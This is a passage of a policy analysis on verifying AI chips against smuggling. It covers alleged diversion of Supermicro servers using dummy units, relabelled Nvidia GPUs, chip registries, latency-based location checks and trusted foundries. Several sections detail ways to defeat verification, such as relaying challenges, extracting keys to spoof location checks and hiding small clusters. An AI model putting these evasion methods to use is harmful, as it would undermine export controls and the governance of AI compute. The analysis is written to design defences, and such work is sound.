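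Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them necessarily reached China. Prosecutors give a value for the servers diverted there only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say it was at least $510 million.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

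The group allegedly set out the dummies for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummies and using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. The cameras also recorded them repacking the dummies in Supermicro's boxes.

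Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice. The indictment also accused him of lying to the Commerce officer at the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

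On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, helped ship them to China, and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao and Chang are fugitives. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven.

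### How the dummies could pass

The alleged preparations suggest what the group expected inspectors to check:

| What an inspector could check | What it seemed to prove | How the group allegedly faked it | What would have exposed the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and leases | Company-1 needed the servers and had room for them | False documents | A visit to the data centre |
| Number of boxes | The servers were still there | Dummies in Supermicro's boxes | Opening boxes and switching servers on |
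| Appearance | Each unit was a Supermicro server | Physical replicas | Switching servers on |
| Serial numbers | These were the servers Supermicro had sold | Labels on the dummies | A signed challenge to each GPU |

Switching on a single dummy would have been enough to expose the deception, since none of them worked. An inspector in a warehouse would need a suitable power supply, but only for one server at a time. The test would be weaker against a group that expected it, because a cheap computer inside the replica could spin the fans and show a convincing start-up screen.

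**A signed challenge** is much harder to fake. The inspector connects a laptop and asks the GPU to sign a fresh random number with the key the maker recorded for it. The inspector should first unplug the server from every network and block radio signals. Otherwise, a small computer in the dummy could relay the challenge to the real GPU in China.

Choosing which boxes to test at random makes it harder to hide dummies behind a few genuine servers. If nine boxes in ten held dummies, testing two at random would expose at least one dummy 99% of the time. If every box held a dummy, testing any box would expose one. The owner must not choose which boxes are tested. The owner must not choose the inspector either, because none of these tests would help with a "friendly" auditor.

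Continuous location data would have worked less directly. A server in a box has no power and cannot report its location, so the data would have shown the servers in a Chinese data centre only if someone there connected them to the tracking system. But it would also have shown that thousands of new servers had never come online, which is odd for a company that has spent so much on them. If $510 million worth of servers loses its value evenly over five years, each month in storage costs $8.5 million.

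None of these checks needs new technology, and checking a sample of 30 servers at ten minutes each would take five hours. The Chip Security Act would allow exporters to rely on periodic audits, so it matters whether the Commerce Department requires auditors to switch the servers on.

### Real GPUs under an invented brand

The Operation Gatekeeper prosecutions of December 2025 involved real hardware with false labels. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) sets out the evidence against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. Tyler Fox is a Commerce Department agent, and his account consists of allegations.

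In May 2025 an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels on GPU baseboards with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of them said this was for "export purposes". New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Since March, a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations stating that similar "adapters" needed no licence and were going to an air freight site near Toronto. Agents detained about $30.3 million of equipment, including 91 baseboards with eight H200s each.

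The network thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return. Before paying, it sent six people to open every box and check the contents against an inventory. Fox alleges that Yuan organised this inspection and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Engineers had also tested earlier shipments before they left the country. The smugglers had good reason to look closely, because a box without working GPUs would have cost them money. An official inspector needs to be at least as thorough but lacks that incentive.

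Yuan seems to have had doubts about using false labels. When a conspirator asked for them on a separate batch of GPUs, Yuan told an employee not to attach them because they could cause problems. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and left the GPUs unmarked.

Genuine labels made it look as if the GPUs were at the warehouse in Southeast Asia, while false labels hid the GPUs that were in New Jersey. Neither scheme changed the keys inside the real GPUs. A customs officer could not easily check those keys, because a bare baseboard needs a server to run it. The officer would do better to open the box and compare the contents with pictures of restricted products. If the GPUs had been governed, though, their rule would still have applied in China, regardless of their labels.

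### Four ways to fake a governed chip

A label stops identifying a chip if someone moves the label. A cryptographic identity is harder to move, but an owner can still attack the key, the connection to the verifier, or the verifier's list of known chips.

| Deception | Main defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label | A fresh challenge to a key on the die | Copied keys and relayed answers |
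| Copying a key | A different key in every chip, protected against extraction | An owner willing to extract keys one by one |
| Having a genuine chip answer for another | Testing without a network, timing the answer, or tying the report to the work | A genuine chip close to the one it answers for, if the verifier relies on timing alone |
| Showing declared chips while undeclared ones work elsewhere | A registry that starts at the factory, with checks on electricity use | Chips missing from the registry, in clusters too small to notice |

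The third deception is the relay attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated on a cloud customer. The fourth is the hardest to detect by checking chips, because every declared chip is genuine and in the right place.

### Chip registries

A registry would list every governed chip from the day its maker finished it. Each entry would need the chip's identity, public key, current owner and expected location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with location checks.

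A registry lets a verifier compare the chips a company bought with the chips it can show it has. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. A verifier who found such a gap would know which company to question and roughly how many chips to ask about, but not where the chips went.

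A registry of serial numbers alone would not have exposed the dummies. If the stickers carried the numbers of servers Supermicro had sold, every number would have matched. The registry also has to hold public keys, and inspectors have to use them. The keys can also reveal some copies. If devices in Malaysia and China respond with the same identity within a few milliseconds of each other, at least one is a copy. An owner could avoid detection by letting only the copy respond.

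The list must also be complete. Chips sold before the registry began and extra chips from a dishonest factory would not be on it. A verifier can look for these chips by monitoring electricity use. Ansari notes that energy data can reveal large GPU clusters and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers could draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. Ten servers would draw 100 kilowatts, which a factory could easily hide. A verifier also cannot use electricity data to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

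### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) protects against copied keys by deriving the key from tiny, random differences between chips. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and small mismatches between its transistors usually push it to the same value. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and the maker cannot choose it.

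Some cells are so evenly balanced that their starting values change from one start to the next. Suppose a chip reads 1,000 cells, and two readings of the same chip differ in 50 of them. Readings from two different chips would differ in about 500, so it is easy to tell whether two readings came from the same chip. But a key has to be exactly right, so the chip also needs error correction to remove the 50 differences.

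The H100 stores its identity key in fuses, where someone with a good enough microscope might read it. With a physical unclonable function (PUF), there is no stored key to read while the chip is off. The factory also has no copy to destroy, though it still has to record the matching public key honestly.

Researchers have copied some PUFs in the laboratory, so the word "unclonable" is an overstatement. The key also exists inside the chip while it is in use, so a glitch or a firmware flaw could still leak it. A PUF does not prevent relayed answers. It would make keys harder to read from the silicon, which is useful mainly against the better-equipped attackers in Ansari's upper two tiers.

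### Timing a chip's replies

The registry records where each chip should be, and signal delay can be used to test whether the chip could be there. A satellite navigation receiver would be more precise, but owners can feed it false signals, and real signals often do not get through data centre walls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the alternative, a network of "landmark" servers at known places that send messages to chips and time the replies.

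Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A message has to go to the chip and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometres is at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 km of the landmark. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

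The result is a maximum distance because almost every source of error, such as indirect cable routes and equipment delays, adds time. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would take a 3-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 450 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.

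Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the limit on how far away the chip could be. The best-case precision of 20 miles therefore allows only about a third of a millisecond of such delay, and a verifier would need landmarks close to the chips. If a chip needed 4 milliseconds to sign its reply, the limit would grow by 400 km. The verifier can avoid this by timing a short unsigned reply that only the chip could produce, and asking for the signature afterwards.

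The method may not be precise enough near a border. If a data centre is 50 km from China and its replies are consistent with a distance of up to 200 km, the chip could be on either side. Landmarks in several directions would narrow the area, but only if their connections to the chip were fast and direct.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This should expose someone who takes a few servers out of a working cluster, because a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. It would do less against a scheme like the alleged Supermicro one, where whole shipments went to China and the servers could still have confirmed that they were together.

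### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown's research centre CSET, compared ways of verifying chips' locations on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favoured a central system based on timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET judged timed replies more robust than other ways of locating chips remotely, than inventory software, and than inspections by mail or video. The dummy servers show that video inspection is weak, since a good replica looks the same as a real server on camera.

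CSET concluded that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS was more optimistic, estimating in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two may differ partly because CSET's system also needs inspectors. CSET expects timed replies to be cheaper than inspections in the long run, because an inspector's work grows with the number of chips, while a landmark can time many more replies at little extra cost.

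CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that regulators can see what works before they require one. It also says a single body should know where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in looking for evidence against its own customers.

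CSET also warns that the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest aim than proving where every chip is.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection for customers who cooperate. The article's other point, that a chip's location means little without context, is harder to answer. A GPU that stays in Singapore can pass every location check while doing all its work for a customer in China over the internet.

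### Silent chips and moved keys

A chip that is switched off, in a box or disconnected cannot reply. Smugglers might have it, but it might also be under repair or cut off by a power failure or a blocked network port. If 2% of a million exported chips were offline at any time, the regulator would have 20,000 missing replies to explain. Ignoring gaps shorter than a month would remove many innocent cases, but a month is long enough to ship a server to China.

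Someone who already has the chip in China has no reason to let it reply to a location check. The regulator may then know that the chip is missing but not where it is, and can only question the last registered owner or refuse to approve further sales. But if a chip needed a new licence every week, and the regulator issued one only after a successful location check, a chip that stopped replying would soon stop working.

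Combining location checks with licensing fails if the owner extracts the chip's key and uses it on a small computer in Malaysia to answer the location checks. The regulator would issue the next licence, and the owner would forward the file to the real chip in China, where the licence would work normally. Both measures would depend on the same key, so extracting it once would defeat both for that chip.

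The small computer could still deceive an inspector who visited the Malaysian site, because it could sit inside a dummy server and answer a signed challenge correctly even with every network cable unplugged. To detect this, the inspector would also have to give the supposed GPU a heavy calculation that a computer holding only the GPU's key could not finish within a strict time limit.

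## Trusted foundries and accredited suppliers

Checking a chip's key is of little use if someone at the factory copied the key or certified a false one. The US military has a similar worry about the custom chips in its weapons, so since 2004 it has run the Trusted Foundry programme, which approves the companies that design, make and package them. A regulator could supervise the production of governed AI chips in a similar way, but a treaty between rivals would need factories that both sides trust.

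### A contract with IBM

As chip production moved to Asia in the early 2000s, the Defense Department feared that foreign suppliers would give adversaries a chance to steal secret designs or hide malicious functions in chips. A Navy engineer told a House hearing in 2015 that changing one transistor might be enough to make a system fail, according to Federal News Network.

According to the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Pentagon agency that now manages the programme, guidance from January 2004 required the most critical military systems to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. The Defense Department and the NSA started the programme that year with a single supplier, IBM. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that no other US-based company could make the advanced chips they needed.

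In 2006 the department began to add firms with older technologies. It now requires accredited suppliers for any chip designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up the vast majority of the chips the military buys. An AI GPU bought off the shelf would therefore be exempt.

### What accreditation covers

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the steps for which a company can be accredited, including design, making masks, making wafers, packaging, testing and acting as a broker. Many companies are accredited for only some of these. In the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017), for example, a plant in Vermont was accredited to make masks and wafers, while a firm in California was accredited only to package and test. A customer therefore has to use an accredited company for every step. It also has to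 ask each company for its trusted process, because the same plants do ordinary commercial work.

To qualify, a company needs security clearances for its buildings and staff, systems for controlling quality and design changes, and a chain-of-custody plan for recording who held the chips at each stage. Chesebrough (2024), a contractor who handles outreach for the programme, lists these criteria.

Classified chips need more separation. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, gives examples such as designing the chip on a classified network, having cleared staff oversee the wafers and masks, and packaging the chip in a protected room. The plant does not need a separate production line. Coleman was the Air Force's chief scientist, and her review presents the consensus of 27 experts she assembled at Congress's request.

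The panel also found that the programme protects secrets better than it protects chips from alteration. It relies on good commercial practice to keep chips free of tampering, but does not verify that they are. A security clearance makes it reasonable to believe that an employee has not sabotaged a chip, but does not prove it. The verifier of a governed chip cares much more about whether someone altered the licence check than about whether someone saw its design.

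### Twenty years behind one supplier

The programme grew from one supplier to 64 by August 2014 and 80 by September 2022, according to Mak and to Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*. The number of suppliers is a poor measure of access to advanced chips. Of the 63 suppliers other than IBM in 2014, only 15 could make chips, and none offered leading-edge technology, even though GAO generously counted anything with features of 90 nanometres or smaller as leading-edge.

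In October 2014 IBM, the Pentagon's sole source of advanced trusted chips, announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its unprofitable chip plants. GlobalFoundries is based in the United States, but its main investor was a fund owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates, so the sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The sale went through in July 2015, and the Pentagon then depended on a foreign-owned company for its advanced trusted chips.

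Mak criticised the department for planning for malicious code and leaks but not for the loss of its only supplier. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had called for urgent action on chip supply ten years earlier. By 2015 GAO could find no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants.

The gap between accredited and leading-edge processes then widened. GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes more advanced than 12 nanometres in 2018 (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). DMEA accredited the company's 12-nanometre process in March 2023, when Nvidia was already selling the H100, which is made with a much more advanced process. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything beyond 12 nanometres. Later in 2023, the Defense Department gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract, worth about $3 billion and the third in a row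 for the same business, as Defense and Munitions reported.

The military buys too few chips to change this. A leading-edge plant costs billions of dollars to build and billions more to run, and its owner has little reason to rearrange it for a customer with small orders. Governed AI chips would not have that problem, since AI companies are among the chip industry's largest customers. But a regulator that approved only a few plants could become just as dependent on one of them.

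### Evidence about each chip

The main alternative is to collect evidence about the chip at every stage, wherever the work happens. The Pentagon called this microelectronics quantifiable assurance. The panel described it as "trusting data", whereas the older programme relies on "trusting humans". Chipmakers already record data to control quality, and the same data can reveal tampering. An unexplained delay might mean that someone had time to interfere with a batch, and production records might show chips that nobody ordered.

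The idea came from a military GPS receiver program. The receiver's chip needed a process that no accredited plant offered, and the department refused to waive the rule. The program's managers then worked out other safeguards, which the department accepted as a pilot. Getting access to the technology took them more than two years.

A larger trial, RAMP, put three military chip designs through two commercial foundries, with Microsoft as lead contractor. Almost all the data the government asked for already existed, but the companies reported it by hand and in different formats, and were reluctant to share proprietary information. The trial ended at the finished wafer, so it did not cover packaging.

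That omission matters because Coleman's panel rated packaging among the riskiest stages, along with design, testing and configuration. The Pentagon had concentrated its protection on making masks and wafers, which the panel rated least risky because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change them without being noticed.

The panel's ranking is compatible with Ansari's concern about changes that spread to a whole production run, because the panel thought an altered wafer would do great harm but was unlikely. However, the panel was considering an outsider who has to get past an honest foundry. If the suspect is the foundry or its government, the people who would normally notice the change may have made it themselves.

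The Pentagon told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition to measured assurance until someone had proved it at least as protective as the old method. A congressional committee replied that this test might be impossible to meet, since nobody can really prove any security model. Coleman's panel supported measured assurance but rejected the name, because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified", only judged from evidence. It wanted the Pentagon to use both methods, relying on production data to detect alterations and cleared staff to protect secrets.

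### Policy in 2026

The Pentagon has largely followed that advice. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) replaced "quantifiable" assurance with "evidence-based" assurance. Military buyers can use evidence-based assurance alongside accredited suppliers or other methods that senior officials approve. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when these are available.

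In August 2026 the NSA published two reports on custom chips in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, from design software to components licensed from other companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other sets out protections for the lowest of three planned levels of assurance. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, notes that the guidance mainly addresses packages with a single die and excludes firmware. A leading AI accelerator has several dies in its package and depends on firmware for much of its security, so the guidance would leave out some of the parts a verifier most needs to check.

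Two programmes at Intel are meant to close the gap in advanced manufacturing. RAMP-C, which is separate from RAMP, began in 2021 and paid for companies to design and test chips on 18A, Intel's newest process at the time. Intel (2026) announced in July that it had completed RAMP-C and that customers could move on to Secure Enclave, which is supposed to produce such chips for the government in volume.

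Intel (2024) put the Secure Enclave award at up to $3 billion. The programme is secretive, and Fortune (2024) reported objections from rival chipmakers and concern in Washington about relying on one company. The government later took a 10% stake in Intel (Urwin, *The U.S. Is Counting on Intel to Fuel Its AI Ambitions*). The Pentagon may therefore depend on Intel for advanced chips much as it once depended on IBM, except that the government now owns part of the supplier.

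Nvidia ran test chips under RAMP-C, but its 2025 deal to invest $5 billion in Intel included no promise to have Intel make its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. In the second quarter of 2026, only $293 million of the Intel foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue came from outside customers. Intel has an advanced American process but has yet to show that it can make leading AI accelerators for other companies at scale.

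TSMC makes and packages most of those accelerators, mainly in Taiwan, using memory largely from South Korea. Its Arizona plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in October 2025, but at that point the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A rule requiring American assembly would therefore run into a shortage of packaging capacity before a shortage of wafers, and packaging is one of the stages Coleman's panel considered riskiest.

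### Steps to control for a governed chip

A regulator would not have to run the whole factory. The table combines the panel's ratings with the points where someone could defeat a governance rule.

| Step | Panel's rating of the risk of alteration | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | A hidden way around the licence check | Independent review of the governance block |
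| Masks and wafers | Medium to low | The same altered check in every chip | Production data and sampled dies |
| Packaging | High | An added component | Sampled packages |
| Testing, including key injection | High | Copied keys, or certificates for chips that don't exist | Keys made inside the chip, with witnesses when the maker certifies them |
| Configuration, including fuses | High | Debugging left on or rollback protection left off | A signed report of every fuse setting |
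| Board assembly | Depends on the buyer | A GPU paired with the wrong security co-processor | Witnessed pairing and a signed parts list |

Key injection deserves the closest control, because a copied key can defeat location checks, licensing and inspection together. If the chip generates its own secret, as Caliptra 2.0 allows, nobody at the factory needs to handle it. The regulator then has to control only the machine that signs the chips' certificates. That machine could cap the number of certificates at the number of finished chips, which would prevent a dishonest factory from creating spare identities.

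Fuses should be set in the same session. The chip would report its settings, and the machine would issue a certificate only if debugging was off and rollback protection was on. If a GPU relies on a co-processor outside its die, pairing has to wait until the board exists. The GPU should not work until it is paired, so that a thief gains nothing by stealing it between the two stages.

Loading keys and setting fuses are steps small enough to supervise. If they took a minute per chip, a million chips would take 16,667 hours, or just under a year for two stations running day and night. The stations could be at the packager's site in Taiwan, with inspectors present, so a regulator would not need to wait for American packaging plants.

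Supervising the whole factory could cost far more. Coleman's panel heard estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding classified handling to a commercial process, and considered none of them credible without further analysis. Spread over a million GPUs, that would add $200 to $5,000 to the price of each, or 0.7% to 17% if a GPU costs $30,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that the industry might accept an extra 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with support at the highest level. If they are right, the industry might readily accept the low end of the range, but the high end would require a government that considered governed chips a priority.

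### When the accreditor is a rival

American accreditation reassures the American government but would worry China's. The NSA helped to found the Trusted Foundry programme and ran it until 2016, and during that time it also intercepted routers on their way to foreign customers. A Chinese official might reasonably distrust a chip if staff with US security clearances had supervised its keys. American officials would feel the same about a plant that China had approved.

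The programme's secrecy makes this worse, because its clearances and export rules exist largely to keep foreigners away from the work, while a treaty would need foreign inspectors to be present for it. Adding a second set of accreditors would therefore not be enough. The two governments would also have to agree on which parts of the factory were secret and move the governance steps outside them.

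Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find or create a neutral body that all the major powers trusted with such deep access. They want the hardware to take the place of such a body, so their guarantee processor would have an open design and a supply chain that every party could monitor. Random physical checks would have to confirm that the finished parts matched the published design.

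The two states could also share certification by making the machine that issues certificates require a signature from each of them, so that neither could register a false chip alone. But if one state refused to sign during a dispute, production of governed chips would stop, so the treaty would need a rule for that case.

### Scale and trade secrets

Random checks can work at scale, but the number of chips inspectors must test depends on how much cheating the treaty can tolerate. In a production run of a million GPUs, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial cluster. By the same calculation as for counterfeit parts, inspectors would need to test about 300 GPUs to be 95% sure of catching the cheating if the owner had altered 10,000 chips, and about 3,000 if the owner had altered only 1,000.

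Destroying 3,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $90 million, or 0.3% of the value of the run. Laboratory time is a tighter limit. Imaging a block the size of Caliptra was estimated earlier to take 13 hours, so 3,000 chips would occupy one microscope for almost four and a half years, or ten for more than five months. Each state would want its own microscopes and staff to read the images. Imaging could still miss lookalike cells.

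Trade secrets are a harder problem. The Pentagon struggled to get complete designs even for the military GPS chip, which its own contractors were developing. The contractors had licensed parts of the design from other companies, and they left some of those parts out of the files they delivered because of confidentiality agreements. This limited the government's ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would have much stronger reasons to withhold their designs from a rival state's inspectors.

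Petrie and Aarne propose making as little as possible depend on the secret parts. In their "interlock" design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that carries data in and out of the accelerator, so a verifier does not need to trust what happens inside the accelerator. They suggest building it by modifying the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to others. A third party might be able to do this without Nvidia's help. Inspectors could then study the open guarantee processor in full while the accelerator's design stayed secret.

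I would be a mistake to think this removes the GPU's maker from the problem.

Every accelerator leaves the foundry before anyone adds a separate guarantee processor, so someone could divert some accelerators before that step. Petrie and Aarne note that diversion is harder when the processor is on the accelerator's own die, but a governance block there would need the chipmaker's cooperation and years of preparation. With separate parts, inspectors would have to count all the dies leaving the foundry, including those that failed testing, and match them against finished enclosures. Nvidia and TSMC would have to reveal how many chips they make and how many fail, which is sensitive but much less so than the designs.

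A large advantage of separate parts is that they could also govern existing chips. Two states could bring their accelerators to a jointly run site and fit the processors and enclosures there, with both sides watching. If an eight-GPU server took four hours of labour, a million GPUs would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. But the site could handle only the accelerators that each state declared, and an owner could separate a retrofitted processor from its GPU more easily than one built into the die.
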